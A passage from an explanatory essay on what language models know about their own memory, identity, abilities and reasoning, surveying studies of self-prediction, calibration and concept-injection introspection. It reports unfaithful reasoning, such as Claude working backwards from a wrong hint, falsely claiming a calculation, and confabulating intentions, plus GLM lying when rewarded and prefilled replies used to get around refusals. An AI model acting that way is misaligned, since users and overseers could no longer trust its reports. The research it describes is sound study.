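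A model can't automatically reverse a fact in its prompt either. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes GPT-2-sized models that read a sentence about a father and son, then prefer the wrong name when completing the reversed statement. Attention makes both names available, but a model still has to learn how to use them.

### Keeping an unstated number in mind

The context window resembles working memory less closely in capacity and control. According to *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), people can hold about four chunks of information in working memory. The models tested, including GPT-5.4, scored close to the maximum on memory tasks designed for people, and the researchers had to add an artificial bottleneck to make a model remember like a person. People also choose what to keep in mind and change it as needed, whereas the survey *Memory in the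 Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the context window as mostly a "passive, read-only buffer".

People can think of a number without saying it. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do the same. Attention doesn't rule this out, because the keys and values for "I've thought of a number" could in principle contain the number. The researchers asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times each.

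If a model really picks a number and answers honestly, the rates at which it says yes to the ten numbers must add up to 1. A model that always picks 7 would always say yes to 7 and never to the others, while one that picks at random would say yes to each number 10% of the time. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, so they almost always denied having chosen the number they were asked about. GPT-4o's August 2024 version had a total of 1.085, close to the correct value, but this was probably luck. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, its total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty.

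In a second test, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The run ended when no object on the researchers' list fitted all the answers. Huang and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o the correct rankings of the objects, naming the object for it at every turn, or both:

| Added to the prompt | Runs with no contradiction | Average questions before a contradiction |
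|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% | 75 |
| Rankings | 3.0% | 55 |
| The object | 21.0% | 68 |
| Both | 27.5% | 88 |

Huang and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the main difficulty is keeping the object in mind. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in almost three-quarters of the runs when the object and the rankings were both in its context, so most of the failures must have another cause. It may have made mistakes in the comparisons themselves, or lost track of the right information in a long conversation.

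In the third test, a magic trick, the model had to think of four numbers, rearrange and discard them as instructed, and name two numbers that would match if it had followed every step. Without writing anything down, most models succeeded in fewer than 10 of 150 attempts, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, succeeded in 39. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, succeeded in all 150, and o3-mini in 145. Some successes may be luck, because a model that gives 7 twice also passes, and 7 was the matching number in two-thirds of o1-mini's successes.

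The reasoning models succeeded because they wrote the four numbers into the context window as they worked, which made the numbers available to attention. The newest of the 17 models dates from April 2025, and assistants that reason before answering are now common. These assistants may do well on all of these tests, but only if the software keeps their reasoning, which contains the choice, in the window between turns.

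### Long prompts

A long context window doesn't guarantee that a model will use everything in it. Lampinen and colleagues noticed interference in Gemini 1.5 Flash as they put more documents into its prompt. For their largest sets, they gave it only an eighth of the documents, relying on some of the information being repeated. Even then, the model had trouble working out the properties of a new kind of animal or object when the documents gave only its parent category, and it did little better from the prompt than after fine-tuning.

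The attention formula suggests one reason prompt length could matter. Suppose one relevant token scores 4 and every other token scores 0. With 10 other tokens, the relevant one gets about 85% of the attention. With 1,000 others it gets 5%, and with 100,000 others about 0.05%. A model can compensate by learning to give relevant tokens much higher scores. At a score of 12, the token would get 62% of the attention even among 100,000 others. But the model would have to distinguish relevant from irrelevant text very sharply, which is harder when the window contains many similar passages.

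Meta's developers also had to deal with irrelevant text in training, because they often put several unrelated documents into one sequence. For Llama 3, they blocked attention between the documents. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this made little difference in ordinary pretraining but was important when they trained on very long sequences.

Long windows also take a lot of memory. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on sequences of up to 131,072 tokens. A cache of that length for the 70-billion-weight version would take about 43 gigabytes, almost a third as much as the weights. One copy of the weights can serve many users at once, but each long conversation needs its own cache.

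### When the prompt and the weights disagree

A model uses its weights to process the prompt, so it can't read a document without also drawing on what it learned in pretraining. This is a problem when the two disagree. In the earlier example, where a document gives Google's founding year as 2001, the text raises the probability of "2001" as the next token, while the association stored in the weights raises the probability of "1998". The model outputs whichever gets more support, and it may not mention the conflict.

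Which source a model should rely on depends on the task. A summary should follow the document, but someone who pastes in an article and asks whether it is accurate wants the model to check it against the knowledge in its weights. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy argued that models rely on their stored knowledge too much, and that developers should look for ways to remove some of it while keeping the ability to solve problems. Such a model would depend more on its prompt, and would probably be easier to mislead with a false document.

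Stored knowledge can also hide errors in summaries. A model asked to summarize an attached copy of the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* could write much of the summary from its weights, so a good summary doesn't show that it used the attached text. A tester could check by changing a few details in the chapter, such as a name or a sum of money, and seeing which version appears in the summary. The model has no stored version of a private document, but it may still fill a gap with whatever such documents usually contain.

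### Search as a remedy

A search tool copies information from the web into the context window. Karpathy explains that the model writes special tokens to mark the start and end of a search query. The software then pauses the model, runs the search, pastes the results into the window and lets the model continue. Developers teach the model to do this with example conversations that show when and how to search.

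Search should help most with rare facts. Bojie Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which models were unreliable at recalling less popular facts, and looking those facts up worked better. His own results suggest that making models bigger is an inefficient alternative, since each equal gain in rare facts takes about ten times as many weights. Search can also supply facts newer than the training data, which a bigger model still wouldn't contain.

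A model can only use search results if it runs a search first. Recognising a name can stop a model from declining to answer, even when it lacks the requested fact. This happened when Claude was asked for a paper by Karpathy and named one he didn't write. If the same familiarity also makes a model less likely to search, it will skip some of the searches it most needs.

Search also introduces errors that a model working from its weights would not make. The results may be about a different person with the same name. Li removed researchers with common names from his test for this reason, but users may still ask about them. A page may also be false or out of date, and a model that follows its prompt will repeat the mistake. Pages that contradict each other create the same kind of conflict as a document that contradicts the weights, and a large number of results brings back the problems of long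 prompts.

These errors are at least easier to check. An assistant that searches can link to the pages it used, so a user can compare the answer with its source. When an answer comes from the weights, the user has no such page to check, and any reference the model invents may look as convincing as the answer.

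## What does a model know about its identity, abilities and reasoning?

An assistant's statements about itself, like its other statements, come from its weights and its context window, and either may lack the right answer. Pretraining text was written before the model existed, so it can't contain facts such as who built the model, how often the model fails or how it adds two numbers.

### Who built the model

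Falcon 7B's output identified it as an OpenAI model based on GPT-3. Karpathy attributes this to ChatGPT's prominence on the web. Text in which an assistant introduces itself very often mentions OpenAI, so that is the most likely answer from a model with no other information about its identity. He doesn't conclude that Falcon's developers used OpenAI's data. But training on example conversations written by ChatGPT could produce the same answer, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

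Developers can supply a better answer through fine-tuning data or a system message. Allen AI, the research institute that makes the OLMo models, put 240 conversations about identity into its fine-tuning data. When asked for its name, the assistant in these conversations says it is OLMo, from Allen AI. A system message is hidden text at the start of every conversation, and it can state the model's name, its maker and the date when its training text ends. The model can then copy the answer from its context window, and it would copy a false name in the same way. Karpathy describes both kinds of identity as bolted on.

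In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity and found confusion in seven (26%). They counted vague or inaccurate self-descriptions as well as wrong names, but in 63% of the cases the model named the wrong creator. They also collected earlier reports, including one in which Google's Bard told a user who asked in Chinese that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it. This fits Karpathy's explanation, since Chinese text about chatbots probably mentions Baidu much more often than English text does.

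Li and colleagues tested whether the confused models were copies by comparing how often different models used each part of speech. The confused models differed from the models they claimed to be, so Li and colleagues attributed the confusion to hallucination. The comparison is some evidence that the confused models weren't simply rebranded, but it is much weaker evidence about their training data, because a few thousand borrowed conversations could teach a model the wrong name without changing how many nouns it uses. A correct answer about a model's identity isn't informative about its origins either. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, had once appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer, but it gave the same correct introduction every time Li and colleagues tested it.

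In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models (27%) still claimed the wrong developer. The models and questions were different from those of 2024, so the similar percentages don't establish a trend. Five models named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. At least one of the 11 came from Allen AI, so if its training included examples like OLMo's, they were not enough to prevent the mistake. *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to make models misidentify themselves, found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Models have claimed a wider range of makers as more assistants have become famous, as Karpathy's explanation predicts. But developers are also likely to borrow training conversations from famous assistants, so this pattern fits both explanations.

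Reasoning models may do better. The four tested in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. This may be because family names carry over between releases, so older text can contain them, while the latest version's name is new.

A name can also affect how a model behaves. In a study reported by SoylentNews in July 2026, Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim tested Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, two Chinese models that sometimes called themselves Claude. GLM normally gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China. Telling it "you are Claude" raised this to 85%. The name also reduced how often GLM lied when a prompt offered a reward for lying, from 63–69% of cases to 22%. Part of this reduction may not be specific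 to Claude, because other helpful-assistant personas also made GLM lie less. Kimi's behaviour hardly changed with the name. Berczi and Kim concluded that the models' weights contain a description of Claude, but that this doesn't prove their developers trained them on Claude's outputs.

Some answers of "I am Claude" may have been true. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Anthropic said Moonshot had forwarded about 300,000 requests in ten days. Anthropic competes with both companies, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Researchers studying Kimi can rule out forwarding by running its published weights on their own computers.

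### Predicting success at a task

In his 2024 post *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy blamed many of the silly mistakes language models make on a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge". A model that recognized which tasks it couldn't do could decline them or use a tool. He thought better fine-tuning could provide this self-knowledge, and gave as an example Meta's method of training Llama to say when it doesn't know something.

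A model's activations carry some information about whether it can recall a single fact. Forecasting success at a programming task is harder, because the result depends on many steps that the model hasn't taken yet. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

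Newer and more capable models were not generally better at this. Overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models as they became more capable, but Barkan and colleagues found no such trend for the GPT or Llama models. The researchers switched off reasoning in this experiment because a reasoning model could solve the task before giving its forecast.

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of work in sequence, and its earlier offers and results stayed in the context window. If it accepted an offer, it earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would accept only the tasks it could solve and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

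A model doesn't need perfect forecasts to make money. Suppose it accepts only the half of the tasks that it rates most highly, and solves 65% of those. It then earns an average of 65 − 35 = 30 cents per accepted task, or 15 cents per offer. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptance rate to about half and its profits had risen, although it had become no better at telling easy tasks from hard ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers as before and made almost no profit.

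The bad decisions came mainly from overconfident forecasts. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates. A model that puts its chance of success at 70% has good reason to accept, even if the real chance is 50%. They also found that after repeated failures, every model still predicted success more than half the time. The failures were in the context window, but the models didn't fully use them to correct their forecasts.

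Recent coding agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools, have the same problem. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three agents 100 difficult software repairs. They then had a second copy of the same model estimate the chance of success, either before the work, at three points during it, or after seeing the finished repair. The table gives the average estimates during and after the work:

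| Model | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Gemini's average estimate of its chance of success was 99% before it started work. A user who knew only that Gemini solves about 22% of such tasks could forecast better by answering 22% every time.

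The estimates fell by similar amounts during the work whether the repair was going to succeed or fail, so the fall is weak evidence of growing awareness of trouble. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's estimates were too low on average and still barely distinguished repairs that would succeed from those that would fail. Barkan and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet models instead grew more overconfident as they worked. One difference between the studies is that Barkan's models forecast their own success as they worked, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model review the work so far and told it to look for signs of confusion. Seeing more of the work did not reliably improve the forecasts in either study.

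Seeing the finished repair didn't clearly help either. In one task, the copy that saw only the problem gave a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on a technical name that it couldn't look up. The copy that saw the repair found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the repair failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. A finished repair usually looks plausible because the model wrote it to look like a solution, and a copy with the same weights may miss the same mistakes.

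Bias toward their own work explains little of the models' overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 percentage points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs higher than its own, and both were overconfident regardless of which model had written the code.

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. The share of failed repairs that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by almost the same amount, so the model became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Statistically adjusting its original estimates to fit known results gave much better calibration. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further on failed repairs than on successful ones, which would be a real improvement, but the evidence was weak.

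Not all of the newest models are overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify which of several answers a particular author, such as a 17-year-old, had written, and to state their confidence. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, worse than the one in three expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%. A more accurate model can therefore still be badly calibrated, in this case by being underconfident. The test covered a single kind of judgement and measured confidence in answers already given, so it doesn't establish that Claude Fable 5 can forecast its success at long tasks.

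### An emoji that does not exist

A model can also be wrong about which symbols it can produce. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse emoji. According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, an X user posted a screenshot on September 6, 2025, in which ChatGPT 5 failed to recognise that the emoji doesn't exist. The programmer Theia Vogel then got similarly odd replies from GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published them on her blog, vgel.me.

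Many people also believe that a seahorse emoji exists. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from Vogel for why models believe this. Models may have learned the belief from people who wrote about it, or generalised from the many other sea animals that have emoji. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but it was rejected in 2018.

The false belief explains why a model writes that it will show the emoji, and the way it chooses tokens can explain what it outputs instead. According to an account by Brian Huang, quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a model outputs a token by building up activations that resemble that token's list of numbers. In its final step, it multiplies the activations by the list for every token in its vocabulary, number by number, and adds up the products for each token. The token with the highest total is the most probable. For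 a seahorse emoji, the activations combine "seahorse" with "emoji".

As a much simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the activations are 1 for both "seahorse" and "emoji". A seahorse emoji with the list (1, 1) would score 2. The word "seahorse", with (1, 0), scores 1. A fish emoji has something in common with a seahorse, so its list might be (0.6, 1), which scores 1.6. The vocabulary has no seahorse emoji, so the fish emoji has the highest score.

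This process gives the model no advance signal that there is no token for a seahorse emoji. The activations for "seahorse" and "emoji" can form just as they do for "fish" and "emoji", and the final step always picks from the tokens that exist. Once the fish emoji is in the context window, the model can process it like any other text, which may be why it keeps apologising and trying again in some replies.

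This account comes from blog posts and has been tested much less than the work on refusal, but anyone could check its predictions. If it is right, models should also struggle with other plausible emoji that don't exist, and they should do better when the prompt includes a complete list of emoji.

### Explaining how it reached an answer

A further difficulty with asking a model how it solved a problem is that the text may not describe the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a result near 92. Other features worked out the last digit exactly, using what was in effect a memorised addition table for single digits. They responded to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and indicated a sum ending in 5.

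Together, the two results give the right answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 within five of 92. Neither is enough alone, since a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a number ending in 5 could be 15 or 85.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, but they found no sign of carrying.

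An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues supports their account of the last digit. The 6-and-9 features also help the model complete academic references, where it predicts the year of publication by adding a journal's volume number to the year before the journal's first issue. For volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, the model adds 36 to 1959 and predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with the 9-and-9 features, the prediction changed to 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9.

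Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, most of which describe carrying. It learns to add because training strengthens whatever internal steps lead to the right next token, and those steps need not match the written explanations. Practice at adding therefore need not improve a model's description of how it adds, or the reverse.

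This evidence comes from one sum in one model from 2024, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation, so it may have missed some carrying. A model may also interpret "how did you get that?" as a request to show why 95 is right, which the school method does.

A model's written reasoning can help produce its answer only if it comes before the answer, because the model uses text it has already written to compute later tokens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where the written steps matched the internal ones. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, its activations included features for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one.

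Researchers can also test written reasoning by asking a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention the hint. Anthropic gave Claude a difficult mathematics problem with an incorrect hint and traced the model's internal computation. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the suggested answer, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it, and presented them as an ordinary solution. These examples show that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but they don't show how often this happens.

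People also give false reasons for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality and didn't mention its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer a plausible reason from general ideas about why anyone would make that choice. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is similar in that it describes how people usually add.

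The comparison explains why a sincere-sounding account can be wrong, but the similarity is limited. The shoppers could remember and report looking at and handling the stockings, even though they missed the effect of position. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying can usually remember doing so, but a model's explanation of a sum may draw only on other people's descriptions of addition. If the model has written out its earlier steps, it has a reliable record of them in its context window. To find out whether it can also report a state it has not written down, researchers have to change that state and see whether the report changes with it.

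## Can a model observe its own internal states?

A model can describe itself correctly without observing its internal states. An assistant that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it learned to say so in training and would say so whatever its activations were. An assistant can also learn about itself by reading its earlier replies in the context window. If it keeps bringing up the sea, it can conclude that something is pushing it towards that subject, but so can anyone else who reads the conversation.

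A model's true report about its internal state counts as introspection only if the state caused the report and the model didn't infer it from outside evidence, such as general knowledge or its own text. A model that can introspect has privileged access, meaning a source of information about itself that outside observers lack.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds the condition that the model must register the state as its own before describing it. Suppose researchers push a model's activations towards "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the push has made that the most probable next word. The report is accurate and the state caused it, but the model had not registered that it was thinking about love before it wrote the word. A better test is to ask whether the model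 notices any unexpected thought, because a push towards "love" doesn't by itself make "yes" more probable.

### Predicting its own answers

Researchers can test for privileged access without looking inside a model, by comparing how well two models predict the same behaviour. In an invented example, they train models A and B on the same set of A's answers, then ask both to predict A's answers to new questions. Always guessing A's most common answer would be right 40% of the time. B is right 45% of the time, and A is right 60% of the time. Both models learned from the same examples, so something else must explain A's 15-point lead.

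A might be better at prediction in general, so the researchers repeat the test with both models predicting B's answers. If A again scores 60% and B 45%, A is the more capable model and the result is not evidence of introspection. If B now scores 60% and A 45%, each model has an advantage in predicting itself.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this comparison with OpenAI's GPT models and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model about a property of its answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as the answer's second character or whether the answer would be an even number. They didn't ask for the answer itself because the model could have ignored the word "hypothetical" and responded to the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples and tested it on questions from datasets not used in training.

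| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted its own answers much more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model overall. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one point.

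The training examples gave only each model's most likely answer, but the models also became better at judging how likely their other answers were. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". On lists of animals, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after it. For a model trained to predict the other model's answers, the gap was 21.3 points.

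In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other questions. They did not retrain it to predict its new answers, but on questions where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model answers questions about its own output by simulating itself. If asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. When asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, the models did no better than if they had always given the most common answer. Self-simulation would explain this, because a model can't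 compute a whole review before producing its first token.

The self-prediction advantage also disappeared on a more practical question, whether a model will abandon its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, scored 76.5%. Both had learned something useful about when Llama gives in, but Llama had no extra information about its own behaviour.

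### The problem of similar models

A model could also have an advantage in predicting itself because other models differ from it in many ways. To continue the invented example, suppose that model C has the same design and training text as A but started training from different random weights. If A's predictions about itself match C's answers 59% of the time, almost none of A's 60% accuracy comes from privileged access. It comes from the similarity between the predictor and the model being predicted, so A would predict any very similar model about as well.

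Song, Mahowald and Hu designed the test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) around this objection. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, including versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in their random starting point. The models compared pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not.

Song and colleagues measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves:

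direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

A model's direct preference for one sentence over another is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model gives the first sentence ten times the probability of the second, the preference is about 2.3. The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, or whether each is acceptable, and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies. If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge of grammar, its replies should track its own direct preferences better than they track those of a near-identical model.

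The models were mostly right about grammar on both measures, so they understood the questions. But the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 294 pairs where the models differed enough to be informative, a model's replies predicted the direct preferences of similar models about as well as its own. Song and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access in a second experiment, on predicting words.

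This weakens Binder and colleagues' main result, since Llama and GPT-4o are far from identical, but it doesn't refute it. Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at it before training. The experiment with Claude's answers comes closer to comparing near-identical models, because the fine-tuned GPT-4o predicted its own answers better than those of the version it came from. But fine-tuning may simply have shifted the model's answers and its predictions in the same direction. It would be more decisive to train two versions of one model, differing only in their random initial weights, to predict themselves and each other.

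A disagreement about what "introspection" should cover underlies these experiments. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a self-report be accurate and caused by the internal state it describes. Suppose a developer turns up the randomness in how the software samples tokens. The model writes a bizarre paragraph, reads it back and reports that its randomness setting must be high. The report is accurate, and the setting caused it by making the paragraph bizarre, so it seems to meet the definition.

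Song and colleagues, in a separate paper that Lindsey discusses, object that anyone could draw the same conclusion from the paragraph. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey prefers this definition. It matches the reason for wanting introspective models, which is to learn things from their reports that a reader of the transcript couldn't work out. But taken strictly, it could exclude Binder and colleagues' result even if no other model could match Llama's predictions, because anyone who can run Llama can find out how it would continue a sentence by giving it the sentence, which takes about as much computation as asking it to predict the continuation. Lindsey would call that result self-modelling and keep "introspection" for access to internal states.

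### Describing a trained tendency

A tendency stored in the weights is harder to classify. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways and then asked them directly about the behaviour. A model trained to make risky decisions described its attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking". According to Song and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. The models had acquired the tendencies they described from examples of the behaviour.

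An outsider who read the training examples could also describe the tendency, so this result would not meet Binder and colleagues' definition, which excludes any fact that follows from the training data. But the model didn't have those examples in its context window when it answered. It could rely only on its weights, which training on the examples had changed, and that change somehow affected its description of the tendency as well as its choices.

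The simplest explanation is that training on risky choices strengthens everything the model associates with risk. The model would then choose the riskier lottery and also be more likely to describe its attitude as "risk-seeking", much as pushing a model towards "love" makes it produce the word "love". Lindsey cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which the researchers instilled a tendency only by adding a trained vector to the model's activations, and the model could still describe that tendency. He takes this as a sign that introspection contributes, but a vector that roughly means "risk" would have the same effect.

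Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, which Lindsey also describes, is harder to explain this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. For apartments, for instance, size might count twice as much as noise. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own decisions, and further training made the reports better. A general association with risk or caution can't explain accurate reports of specific weights. But the training examples implied the weights, so the models may have learned them as facts about the examples instead of by observing how they decide.

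### Inserting a concept

Lindsey tested access to internal states more directly by changing a state and checking whether the model's report changed too. To get a vector for a concept such as dust, he asked various Claude models to "Tell me about" the word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while the model processed the question and replied. Other researchers used the same kind of steering to make models decline or answer questions.

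A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, said that a thought had been injected, identified the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. The last requirement excludes cases where the model writes "dust" for no apparent reason and then infers from the word that someone interfered. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect a thought.

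These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". If researchers inject a concept in 500 of 1,000 trials, a model like this will detect about 100 of the injections, miss 400, and correctly say "no" in the 500 trials without one. Every "yes" is right, but 400 of the 900 "no" answers, or 44%, are wrong. A "no" therefore lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

In one failure, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". In another, with "amphitheaters" injected in a later layer, it started to deny an injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of the denial, and then changed its answer. The injection affected the model's words before it affected its report, as would happen if the model inferred the injection from its own text. At high injection strengths, the model stopped answering the question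 and wrote about the concept.

Lindsey tested whether injections make the model say yes to anything by asking it unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The injections didn't make it say yes more often. The push towards "dust" might also make the model claim a detection because that gives it an opening to write about dust. So he told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which gave it an opening either way. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

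Both controls support the view that something in the model responds to the injection itself. But the ability almost disappeared without the explanation of injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one, yet he found signs of introspection in only 2 of 50 trials. An assistant's description of an unusual inner state is therefore not reliable evidence that it has one.

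Training after pretraining also matters. In Lindsey's tests, no base model detected injections more often than it falsely reported them. Versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals detected more injections in some cases, but several also reported injections that had not happened. How readily a model reports a thought therefore depends partly on how it was trained to act as an assistant, which makes comparisons between models hard to interpret.

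### Noticing without identifying

In a successful trial, the model notices an injection and then names the concept. Ordinary steering explains the naming, because once the model has written that it detects a thought about something, the injected vector makes the right word probable. Lindsey thinks the noticing is the part that needs explaining. He suggests that the model may have a mechanism that responds when activations differ from those expected in the context.

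Tests using vectors with no known meaning offer some support for this. Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, though these vectors had to be much stronger. It reported reversed concept vectors about as well as ordinary ones when the reversed vectors were twice as strong. In both cases it named words with no apparent pattern, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". The model may have detected the injection but made up the description, which would be confabulation about an internal state.

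Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) score the two steps separately in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. One grader checks whether a model reports an injection, and another checks whether it also names the right concept. A further test forces the model to name a concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic*. If they are right, a model can detect that something has disturbed its activations without detecting what. When it names the right concept, that could be only because the disturbance also steers its choice of words, without the model ever representing "a thought about dust".

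Researchers haven't agreed on whether a model can observe its own internal states. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work by Lederman and Mahowald, a sceptical paper by Singh and colleagues, *Can LLMs introspect? A reality check*, and a paper by Fornasiere and colleagues, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. Dropout sets some activations to zero, and Gaussian noise adds random amounts to them. Neither carries a concept, so recognising them would be better evidence that a model can detect disturbances in its activations than that it can read its own thoughts.

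Models also don't encounter anything like injection in normal use. Lindsey's experiment closest to normal use relies on the fact that software can write the beginning of a model's reply, which people sometimes do to get around its refusals. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a sentence, forced the reply to be an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said that this was an accident.

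The model could have worked this out by rereading the sentence, since nothing in it suggests bread. But when Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations on the sentence, before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. The text was always the same, so the model must have been using its earlier activations, which attention makes available to it. This is good evidence that an internal state can affect a self-report, but it also shows that an injected state can produce a false claim of intention.

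### The small part of the activations that reaches words

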